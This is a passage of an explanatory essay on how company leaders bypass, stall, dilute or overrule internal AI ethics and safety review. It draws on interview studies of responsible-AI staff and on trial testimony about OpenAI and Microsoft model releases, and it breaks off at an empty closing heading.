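# How executives and principal investigators override ethics review in AI projects

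## Internal ethics review and the points where a leader can intervene

In an internal ethics review, an organisation examines its own artificial intelligence (AI) project for ethical, equity or safety problems before or during its development and release. Reviewers might check whether a hiring tool marks down women, a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier, or a model could help someone build a weapon. Universities reviewed research on people long before they had much AI to review. Technology companies started later, and Microsoft's programme, one of the better documented, has taken cases since 2019. Reviewers nearly always work for the organisation whose project they are judging, or at its invitation, so the executive or senior researcher who wants the project finished tends to have some influence over the review. Often that influence is enough to get the project through whatever the reviewers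 think.

### Who does the reviewing

In a large company, ethics review is usually done by a responsible-AI team, a permanent staff group that writes the rules and checks products against them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an Office of Responsible AI, a council of vice presidents under the company's president and its chief technology officer, and "champions" in the product groups. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. It also reviewed more than 450 "Sensitive Uses", meaning systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

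A release board has the narrower job of considering whether a particular model may be released. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group for this. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's published rules for testing its most capable models, sets out the group's duties. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was to review new OpenAI models before release. A release can also be internal. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), deployment to the company's own staff is a separate stage between research and external deployment.

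Some companies have outside advisory boards of academics, lawyers or campaigners who meet a few times a year. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists several, some of them short-lived. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had a board of eleven. Google announced a council of eight and shut it down a week later. SAP, the business-software company, combines an outside board with an internal ethics committee, an arrangement that *SCOR* (2025) presents as a good example.

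In universities, the usual reviewer is a research ethics committee, which in the United States is called an institutional review board (IRB) and reviews research on human subjects. The principal investigator (PI), who leads a funded project and is responsible for its money, staff and conduct, brings the project before the committee. A few companies have set up similar committees. According to Schuett and colleagues, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins.

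Finally, an organisation can place an ethicist in the project to sit in on meetings and see design choices while they are still easy to change. OpenAI began a variant of this in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose people work on site at OpenAI to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

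### Advisory and binding review

The effect of a reviewer's objection depends mainly on whether the review is advisory or binding. A decision-maker may ignore the finding of an advisory review, but a project under binding review may not proceed without the reviewer's approval.

OpenAI is unusually open about the fact that its internal safety review is advisory. Under Appendix B of its 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI writes that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This clause sensibly prevents a committee from blocking a release by failing to meet, but it also means that the chief executive can skip the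 reviewers without breaking a rule. The company's board of directors may reverse the decision.

These rules may not last. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still refers readers to Appendix B for details of who decides on deployment, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

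Binding review is rarer. Schuett and colleagues surveyed ethics boards in 2023 and found only one, Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions bound the company. It rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, not on the release of AI systems. A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues thought it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding.

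Even a binding rule needs someone to apply it. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme under which AI developers publish accounts of their safety practices, Microsoft pledges to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The pledge as worded has no commercial exception, but someone at Microsoft has to judge what counts as sufficient, and a leader who controls that judgement could keep a project going without breaking the pledge.

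An override occurs when someone with more authority than the reviewers decides to proceed with a project against the reviewers' finding or without the required review. A bypass is an override in which the project never reaches the reviewers.

### A companion chatbot goes to review

In a hypothetical case, a company of ninety people, three of them on a responsible-AI team, plans to launch a companion chatbot on 1 June. The bot remembers what users tell it, talks like a friend, and messages users who have been away for a few days. The head of product is responsible for the launch date, which the chief executive has already mentioned to investors.

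The bot reaches the reviewers only if somebody decides that the review applies. The head of product bypasses review by answering "no" to the intake form's question about emotional support and filing the bot under entertainment, which leaves only the completed form as a record. Microsoft sorts projects in a roughly similar way, using staff's answers to a few factual questions to determine which requirements each project must meet. The company has added quality control to that process. On paper, the process would flag this bot, because Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers open-ended conversation with memory across sessions. The policy requires limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

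Even an honestly completed form won't send a project to review for a risk the rules don't cover. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, rather than the people launching the product, decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case. But the framework tracks only a few capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI handles persuasion and users' emotional well-being by other means, so a bot that made people dependent on it would not go to the group for that reason.

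Suppose the head of product does answer honestly. The reviewers still depend on what the product team tells them, and the team sends transcripts of adults in their first week with the bot. It leaves out a three-month pilot in which several teenagers stopped seeing their friends. So the reviewers see less evidence of harm than the company has. Real reviewers often depend to some degree on what the company gives them. OpenAI's group works from two reports the company compiles, one on the model's capabilities and one on the planned safeguards, although the group can order deeper tests and ask independent experts for an opinion.

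One of the reviewers hears about the pilot and asks for the logs on 20 May. The head of product agrees at once, but the logs do not arrive until 29 May. Nobody has refused anything, yet the delay stalls the review until it can no longer affect the launch. It must be especially easy to stall a part-time board, or to act before it can respond. Axon's board met officially twice a year, with ad hoc contact in between. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board will not cope with an emergency if it can hold extra meetings only when the company asks for them.

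Diluting means weakening a finding, or the conditions attached to it, while the review runs its normal course. Suppose the reviewers have another month, and their draft tells the company to keep under-18s off the bot and switch off the messages to absent users. After two meetings with the head of product and a lawyer, the final version recommends that the company "monitor engagement among younger users". Diluting is the hardest of these moves to detect afterwards, because the file holds a finished report with the reviewers' names on it, and only the earlier drafts would show the change. OpenAI promises to document its group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information.

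If the reviewers refuse to soften the draft, the chief executive can read it and launch anyway. The finding then stays as the reviewers wrote it, and a named person has gone against it. This breaks a rule only if the review was binding, and in this company, as in most, it was advisory.

A leader who appoints, pays and dismisses the reviewers can affect all the earlier steps without intervening in any of them. The three reviewers report to the head of product, who sets their bonuses, so they may well soften the draft before anyone asks. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, chooses the chair, and decides whom to reappoint. Schuett and colleagues note that senior management can disband an internal board at its discretion, and that the board's members have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome.

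Outside reviewers are better placed to resist a leader's pressure, but they are still vulnerable to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that a high-level board, perhaps made up of independent experts, should make the final decisions about how a company uses its own models internally. A footnote concedes that an external board may not be enough if others can disband or overrule it. Outside members can also come to depend on the company's money. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each board meeting they attended. Meta funds its Oversight Board, but put a trust and a separate company between itself and the board's members.

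### Authority alone

The leader does not have to win the argument about the chatbot at any of these points. People who design review processes know this. In *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics*, Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka (2024) detailed how to build equity checks into Scrum, a popular method of running software projects in cycles of a few weeks. Their safeguards include a governing committee on which affected people hold the majority, and a procedure for pausing the work. In the limitations section, they concede that a powerful stakeholder, "such as an Executive or Principal Investigator", could derail the process or end it by "squashing the system with their authority". They also acknowledge that powerful members of the organisation can easily override the pause procedure.

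They also criticise EDAP, an earlier protocol for ethical software development, for assuming that power plays no part and that everyone involved is an ideal actor. They avoid those assumptions in their own process, but they do assume that the organisation already cares about equity, which comes close to assuming the problem doesn't exist. To their credit, they list this assumption openly.

The concession is a judgement about the design of the process, and Hundt and colleagues do not estimate how often leaders do any of this. Still, little seems likely to stop them when the review runs inside a project whose budget and staff they control. Two other weaknesses on the list probably make this worse. Few people on a typical team know enough to assess an equity problem, so a leader who dismisses one meets little informed resistance. And organisations disproportionately force out people who call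 attention to problems or injustices when those people belong to groups that already face discrimination. Hundt and colleagues also mention the common gap between written policy and practice, which scholars of organisations call decoupling. Because of this gap, a company can have every form and committee described in this section and still launch the chatbot unchanged.

### How overrides become known

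Most of what outsiders know about real overrides comes from people on one side of a dispute, and different kinds of evidence can support different kinds of claims.

Sworn testimony is the most formal kind of evidence. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, but may still misremember or have an interest in the outcome. In May 2026 a court in California played the recorded testimony of Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she accused Altman, the chief executive, of falsely telling her that the legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the deployment safety board. This is one executive's account of what another told her, and she gave it in a suit brought by Elon Musk. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*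 pointed out that Musk could gain by hindering a competitor to his own AI company.

Lawsuits also bring out internal documents. Fortune (2026) reports that jurors in the same trial saw text messages Altman and Murati exchanged in 2023, during the few days when the board had removed him. Messages written at the time aren't shaped by hindsight, but lawyers choose which ones the jury sees. Leaks have a similar weakness, because the leaker chooses which documents to release.

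Press reports are harder to weigh when the company contradicts them. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Readers outside the company have no good way to tell which account is correct.

Public resignations identify who objected. According to Schuett and colleagues, nine of the eleven members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned publicly after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Interview studies reach ethics staff who would never resign in public. Company reports count reviews, such as Microsoft's 2,500, but these counts cannot show how often a leader bypassed review.

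Nearly all of these sources are skewed towards disputes that became public. Schuett and colleagues observe that insiders often keep quiet because they feel torn between their values and their loyalty, or because they fear the consequences. A reviewer who softened a draft and kept her job has little reason to tell a reporter, and a team that a leader bypassed may never learn that the project existed. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent open overruling and dramatic departures, and underrepresent stalling, diluting and bypassing. They also leave out reviews that worked, because newspapers won't report that a head of product read a draft and switched off the messages to absent users. Nobody can calculate from the public cases how often leaders override review, or even tell whether an estimate would be too high or too low.

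The same few firms also appear repeatedly in reported cases. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have reporters who cover them full time, opponents rich enough to sue for documents, and former employees whom newspapers will listen to. A ninety-person company with a companion chatbot has none of these, and neither do most university laboratories.

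## What ethics staff say about their power inside companies

Reviewers are best placed to describe the less visible overrides, and since 2019 several groups of researchers have interviewed them anonymously. In these accounts, hardly anyone forbids a review. Reviewers ask a product team for data, time or a design change, and the team agrees that ethics matters but puts its upcoming launch first.

Silicon Valley companies had only recently begun hiring people to work on ethics when Metcalf, Moss and boyd, in *Owning Ethics* (2019), talked to the people doing the work. They called these staff "ethics owners", since in corporate jargon the owner of a project is the person responsible for it, often across several divisions. The researchers worried that older industry beliefs, such as technological solutionism (every problem has a technical fix) and market fundamentalism (the market is the best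 judge), would absorb the new commitment to ethics. For instance, an ethics owner who asks whether a product should exist might end up choosing a software tool to make it fairer. Later interviewees complained more about the practical problem of being responsible for ethics in products that someone else owned.

### Persuading the product team

Most of the detail comes from two interview studies. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at firms with roughly 6,000 employees or more. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023, when some of these professionals' colleagues were rushing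 to add generative AI to products.

Both groups of researchers found that product managers, who run a product's development from day to day, controlled the schedule and resources, and that ethics staff had to win them over. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had worked on a team with its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. Such teams often ended up working with whichever colleagues cared about fairness and had time to spare, which is a poor way to find the riskiest product.

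If nobody had set aside money to relabel a dataset or test a model for bias, ethics staff sometimes tried to persuade the product team to pay from its own budget. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Most teams were pleasant about it. Another interviewee, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, remembered pressure to release the product but no antagonism.

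Reviewers who did get into a project could still lack information they needed. One team had no access to a version of the product that matched what users would see, and could audit it only by writing scripts to scrape its output. A manager elsewhere said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret, which made it hard to plan work that would take months. A product team could create either obstacle out of indifference, without anyone deciding against the review.

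The bluntest account in Ahlawat and colleagues' study comes from an applied scientist whose team joined a high-priority launch three months before release. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but the scientist summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This is the scientist's paraphrase of a conversation, and the product team might remember it differently.

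### Metrics and reorganisations

Many technology companies choose one main metric, such as revenue or monthly users, as their "North Star" and judge teams by how much they add to it. Ethics staff have trouble competing by this measure. One man told Ali and colleagues that a single North Star metric for ethics or fairness would have changed everything.

An intern at a company whose revenue depended on user engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by throttling it. He never saw evidence that concrete, partly because the company's data systems weren't built to produce it, and the feature stayed as it was. The product team did not have to prove that the feature was harmless, so a lack of evidence always favoured the launch. This might have been reasonable if the company had looked hard for harm and found none, but it had spent little on looking.

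Some product teams also assumed that making a model fairer would make it less accurate. A trust-and-safety worker said this fear came up frequently but that he had not seen it happen. His experience doesn't show whether other models would lose accuracy, but it suggests that teams sometimes reject a finding because they fear a loss of accuracy they have not measured.

Frequent reorganisations did further damage. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Because ethics staff depended on personal relationships, a reshuffle could cut them off from the one engineer who returned their messages and leave nobody who remembered what the last team had tried. Managers presumably reshuffled teams for reasons unrelated to ethics, but a reviewer who had spent half a year building relationships with a product team still had to start again. Layoffs did even more damage. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues'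 interviewees lost their jobs before or after the interview, and at one company a volunteer informally took on some of the work of a laid-off senior ethics employee.

### Decoupling

Ali and colleagues use the concept of decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, to explain why companies would hire ethics staff and then give them so little authority. The concept comes from a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. The gap opens when organisations under outside pressure adopt formal structures to look legitimate. A school principal, for example, can announce a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if teachers do, the school may play down the test results that would show whether the policy helped.

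The school could therefore fail in either of two ways, which Bromley and Powell distinguish in a 2012 paper that Ali and colleagues also use. In policy–practice decoupling, people ignore the policy, as when a company publishes AI principles but reviews nothing. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the policy, but it contributes little to the intended result. A company that reviews every product and ships them all unchanged might be an example of this, unless the products needed no changes.

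Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics prone to means–ends decoupling, because its outcomes are hard to measure and it responds to outside demands that have little to do with the company's main business. They call the staff "ethics entrepreneurs" who try to reconnect policy and practice through persuasion because they lack the authority to impose rules. Their success therefore varies with personalities and office politics. One interviewee made a point of finding out who had the most influence on each team before presenting any results.

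They also wrote to ten product managers they knew at very large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. This was a small sample of acquaintances, and some of the firms may have reviewed products without the managers noticing. Still, the result would be odd if ethics review were a routine part of launching a product.

Critics often call such arrangements ethics washing, meaning that a company adopts ethical language or committees to look responsible without changing what it does. Decoupling can happen without bad faith. If an executive sincerely wants ethical products but rewards managers only for shipping on time, the review will still stall. Ali and colleagues also find the charge too simple because their interviewees sometimes got products changed.

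### Who takes the risk of objecting

Without a formal process for raising objections, employees who object take on the risk personally. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that loudly calling for work to slow down or stop was risky because the process had no place for it. Another left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would be the one to find it and would more or less have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He added that the people who have to deliver this kind of news are often too junior to be making the decision.

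Product staff also take a risk if they listen to ethics staff, since their promotions depend on launches and metrics. Interviewees thought the pressure was worst for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were more likely to feel they had to speak up and to meet hostility when they did. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google in 2020 became a public dispute, and ethics staff had her case in mind when they decided whether to object. The sample of 25 is too small to show how much greater the risk is for these staff.

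Engineers outside ethics teams describe something similar. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, asking them to name their own ethical concerns instead of testing them on a ready-made list of principles. The participants were spread across five continents, and some worked at non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. Their concerns ranged from privacy to military uses. Their ability to act on these concerns depended on the company's incentives and on how precarious their own position was, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not get a concern resolved. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need collective power to fix ethical problems, not just help spotting them.

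Scholars in Oslo published a newer survey in January 2026 that suggests many developers at least have something to object to. Of 421 developers who responded in 2024, over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). But their regret doesn't show whether they said anything at the time, or whether anyone overruled them.

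### Reviews that did change products

Ethics review worked at some companies. A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed came from companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment marked a product as a sensitive use, a committee had to approve it, so the review was binding on paper. Those who had been through the process usually liked it, and one described it as a system of checks and balances.

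Ahlawat and colleagues found in 2023 that some companies had made ethics review an ordinary stage of release, alongside the privacy and security reviews. At one of them, review was voluntary at first, and ethics staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Once leadership made it compulsory, staff could insist on essential changes before release and schedule slower ones for later versions. Some senior leaders read the paperwork closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data.

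Ethics staff could win some changes even when they lost the main argument. Before the release of one generative AI product, they wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team refused to change a feature it considered an important selling point, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

Reviewers had the best chance when they could point to a law. One interviewee said that a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives by calling something a legal requirement. Public scandals also helped while they lasted, as did arguments that an ethical fix would please users. When there was no legal risk and the work would substantially hurt the product, a manager who worked on fairness saw "virtually no way" to get it done. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics",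 after the minimum viable product, the barest version of a product that a company can release. Most of the reviewers' successes came from cases where the company had its own reasons to agree, so they provide little evidence about what happens when ethics and profit conflict, which is when leaders have the most reason to override reviewers.

Conditions for ethics staff have probably improved since the earliest interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the older studies, employees who cared about ethics mostly improvised the work themselves. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found dedicated jobs, regular fairness testing and internal audits, and in some companies good documentation counted towards staff performance targets. One researcher went back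 in 2023 to the 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020, and they reported that people around them now took AI ethics more seriously.

More than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This figure counts studies rather than companies, and many of the studies set out to look for obstacles, so it does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, though their findings are unflattering to the industry.

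### How far the interviews can be trusted

None of these studies counts overrides. Researchers can learn from 25 interviews how a review stalls, but not how often. The people who agreed to talk may also be unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those people may have had worse stories that they weren't free to tell, or contented staff may have seen no reason to take part. Both research groups also found some participants through earlier ones, and people tend to recommend colleagues who share their views.

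Ethics staff also often don't know what became of their advice. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could talk at length about measuring a problem, but admitted that they had little insight into how the product team then made its decision. Reviewers therefore can't easily tell whether the team ignored a finding or weighed it carefully and rejected it.

The researchers also did not examine the products to see who was right. A few hints favour the reviewers. A director at a very large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team because such problems rarely surfaced at such a well-managed company, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Interviewees at different companies said that some faults reported in the news after a generative AI release had been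 known internally beforehand, although people tend to remember their correct warnings better than their mistaken ones.

Some reviewers did not want the final say. The applied scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. Another person agreed with their company's decision to release a product it expected to make mistakes, because the company had clearly labelled it as experimental. So a reviewer's lack of authority does not by itself show that a leader has abused power.

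Direct observation would help, but it is rare. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work. A separate team shadowed governance and project meetings at a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible-AI processes. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports that the tools mattered less than the resistance of the practitioners who were supposed to use them. The finding covers only one organisation, but it complicates the picture of executives overriding review, because the organisation wanted the reviews and much of the resistance came from practitioners.

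### What product managers say

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs about using generative AI responsibly. The managers saw themselves as guardrails, keeping to standards that people above them had set. Even if ethics staff think product managers hold the power, the managers did not see themselves as gatekeepers who decide whether an ethically doubtful product goes ahead. One said he trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool he was using.

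Taken together with the earlier interviews, this is rather alarming. The ethics staff are waiting for the product manager to act, while the product manager assumes the ethics staff or the executives have dealt with it. A product could be released without anyone overriding anything, because nobody believed the decision was theirs.

In the survey, 77% of respondents said they or their team lacked clarity about what responsible use looked like, and 37% said they lacked incentives. A quarter had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Respondents who reported that leaders were committed to responsible AI had between 1.9 and 4.4 times the odds of adopting each of eight practices. Smith and colleagues relied on self-reports, and the figures are correlations, so committed leaders may be more common at companies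 that already do this work. Google funded the study. But the result fits what ethics staff had been saying for years, and the respondents had less reason than ethics staff to complain about product managers.

### Ethics suppression at four large companies

Interview studies have barely covered the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study how this work is done at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft from the outside, using corporate documents, public statements, journalism and academic work.

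Frimpong defines ethics suppression as a situation in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. It can come about through five mechanisms:

- **Reduced escalation capacity:** reviewers lack the power to challenge or change a decision.
- **Temporal compression:** faster development leaves less time for review.
- **Strategic prioritisation:** commercial goals push ethical concerns aside.
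- **Organisational fragmentation:** so many departments share responsibility that nobody clearly has it.
- **Institutional visibility without operational authority:** the company advertises its ethics work but gives it little weight internally.

Most of these will be familiar from the interviews. The last nearly restates the definition, so it can't explain much about why suppression happens.

In Frimpong's account, ethics washing mainly concerns the image a company presents to outsiders. Suppression occurs when reviewers lose influence as competition increases, which can happen even at a company that sincerely believes in its principles. This idea closely resembles means–ends decoupling, but Frimpong proposes competitive pressure as a cause and suggests that a review can gain or lose influence over time while its rules stay the same.

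Frimpong argues that Google diluted the authority of its oversight by spreading it across engineering, policy, legal, product and research teams. Frimpong sees the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI and its 2023 leadership crisis as signs that the rush to deploy left less room for caution. Meta, in Frimpong's account, tended to respond to problems after deployment instead of intervening during development. All four companies in the study publicly say they are committed to responsible AI. But the study includes no interviews with anyone at these companies, so their perspective comes only from what they and others have published.

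Frimpong acknowledges this, and also acknowledges having coded all the documents alone. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Frimpong picked companies that faced strong competition and had documented controversies or internal dissent. Without a company under less pressure for comparison, the study can't show that competition weakened their reviews. Microsoft fits the theory least well, because there is less visible evidence of conflict there. Frimpong treats this as a sign that even mature review systems remain exposed to pressure. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if both conflict and its absence count as support. A better test would be to look for a company under the same pressure whose reviewers succeeded in delaying a launch.

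## Keeping a product out of review or leaving too little time for it

A leader who expects an unwelcome finding can decide that the product does not need review, or set a launch date that leaves the reviewers hardly any time. Most of the evidence for both comes from OpenAI, partly because several of its former executives and directors had to answer questions under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

### Deciding that review does not apply

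Someone has to decide which products a review rule covers, and that person often has a product to launch. They may have to judge whether a cheaper version of an existing model counts as a new model, or whether a trial in one country counts as a release. The rule does need limits, because reviewers who received every minor change would soon stop reading carefully.

A lawyer's opinion can presumably stop a review as easily as it can force one. If the legal department says a model is exempt from review, an engineer is unlikely to argue and may not ask to see the advice.

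In a deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, a lawyer asked Mira Murati whether she believed Sam Altman had been telling the truth when he said OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from the Deployment Safety Board. She answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, and found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board anyway, AI Directory reports.

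The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey described what seems to be the same episode in 2025, and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. If it is the same episode, someone could have argued in good faith that a variant of GPT-4 did not need its own review. But it was up to the lawyers or the safety board to accept that argument, and by Murati's account the lawyers had not accepted it.

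Her testimony is good evidence that the clearance did not exist, but weaker evidence that Altman lied. According to techyes (2026), which reproduces The Verge's report, the lawyer's question began "As you understand it", so her answer was about her own understanding. Altman could have misheard Kwon, or taken a vague remark as permission. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and gave the episode as an example of how he made a hard job harder. Field (2026) argues in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the evidence Murati produced mostly confuses her own story. That criticism bears more on her part in Altman's brief removal in 2023 than on what Kwon told her.

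Altman testified six days after the court played the deposition. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports. This statement defends his character in general but doesn't explain where the supposed legal advice came from. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but both still held their posts at the end of September 2026.

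Whatever Altman intended, the model still got its review because the chief technology officer doubted him and could ask the general counsel directly. A product manager three levels down would have been less likely to do either. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a chief executive in the same position might not need to cite the lawyers to avoid a review.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft offered a version of GPT-4 to users in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with OpenAI, had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified about this at the trial, according to AIChief's *Musk's Lawsuit Puts OpenAI's Safety to the Test*, a version of a TechCrunch report.

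A New Yorker investigation of Altman gives more detail, and its two reporters discuss it with a Lawfare editor (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to the Indian news site Madhyamam's retelling, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam adds that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against the test, unless "leadership" here means the directors.

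Microsoft has changed its account of whether it tested GPT-4 in India. In February 2023 the company told Semafor that it had started testing a chat feature there in late 2020, based on "earlier models". Its spokesman Frank Shaw later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. After the New Yorker investigation came out in April 2026, Microsoft confirmed that the tests had involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam. Shaw's denial was wrong, but the statement to Semafor could still be accurate, because the tests might have started with older models and moved to GPT-4 later.

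Microsoft has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, so that fact no longer depends on anyone's memory. The confirmation does not settle whether the test needed the board's approval. The evidence on that question is Campbell's testimony and the New Yorker's reporting. Neither account shows that Altman approved the test. The criticism of him in both is that he did not tell his directors about it, which is a failure to report a bypass rather than a bypass of his own. When two companies agree to share a safety board but only one takes the agreement seriously, the other can release a model before discussing it.

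Campbell did not think the model itself posed a significant risk, but she worried about the precedent. She wanted the companies to have safety processes "we know are being followed reliably" before the technology became more powerful. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk's side, similarly argued that a product that needs a safety review must get one and that "what matters is the process issue". OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that in her speculative opinion OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That may have helped them against Musk, but it has little bearing on whether Microsoft skipped the review.

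The missing review mattered even if the test was harmless, because a company finds out whether a test is harmless partly by reviewing it. Early testers of the Bing chatbot reported problems, and in early 2023 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose wrote about his disturbing conversations with the program, which Microsoft had code-named Sydney. Microsoft then limited its responses. These problems make the test look less trivial, though they don't show that the safety board would have caught them, or even looked for them.

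OpenAI separately warned Microsoft that a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 might give inaccurate and strange answers for some time, according to Siasat's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft integrated the model anyway. The warning was advice from a business partner that Microsoft was free to ignore, whereas the two companies had set up the Deployment Safety Board to review models before release.

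### Approvals that had not happened

A leader can also tell the people above the reviewers that a review has already happened. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of reporting on the company, says directors discovered that Altman had assured them safety panels had approved GPT-4 features that the panels had not approved. According to Hagey's more precise 2025 account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the board had approved only one.

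These are journalists' accounts that depend heavily on directors who later voted to remove Altman. Altman may also have believed what he said, for instance because a colleague had told him the approvals were coming. But the claim could be checked against the safety board's records, and according to Hagey, Toner checked it.

Fortune lists both Toner and McCauley among the trial's witnesses. According to AIChief, McCauley made the broader complaint under oath that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" that the information they received let them make informed decisions. She also testified about what she saw as a pattern of Altman misleading the board. The directors were concerned that he had not told them about the public launch of ChatGPT. Altman's defence of his honesty at the trial applies to these allegations too, but only in general terms.

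A false exemption would have kept Murati's reviewers from examining a model, while a false report of approval would have kept Toner's fellow directors from noticing that the reviewers had not finished. OpenAI's current rules let the directors reverse a decision by leadership, but they have no reason to do so if they believe a safety board has approved a feature. They probably won't ask for the paperwork either, unless they already distrust the chief executive.

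Murati and Toner both discovered the problem by asking someone else to confirm what Altman had told them. Neither check required technical expertise. We don't know how many similar claims, if any, went unchecked at OpenAI or elsewhere.

### Setting a launch date that review must fit

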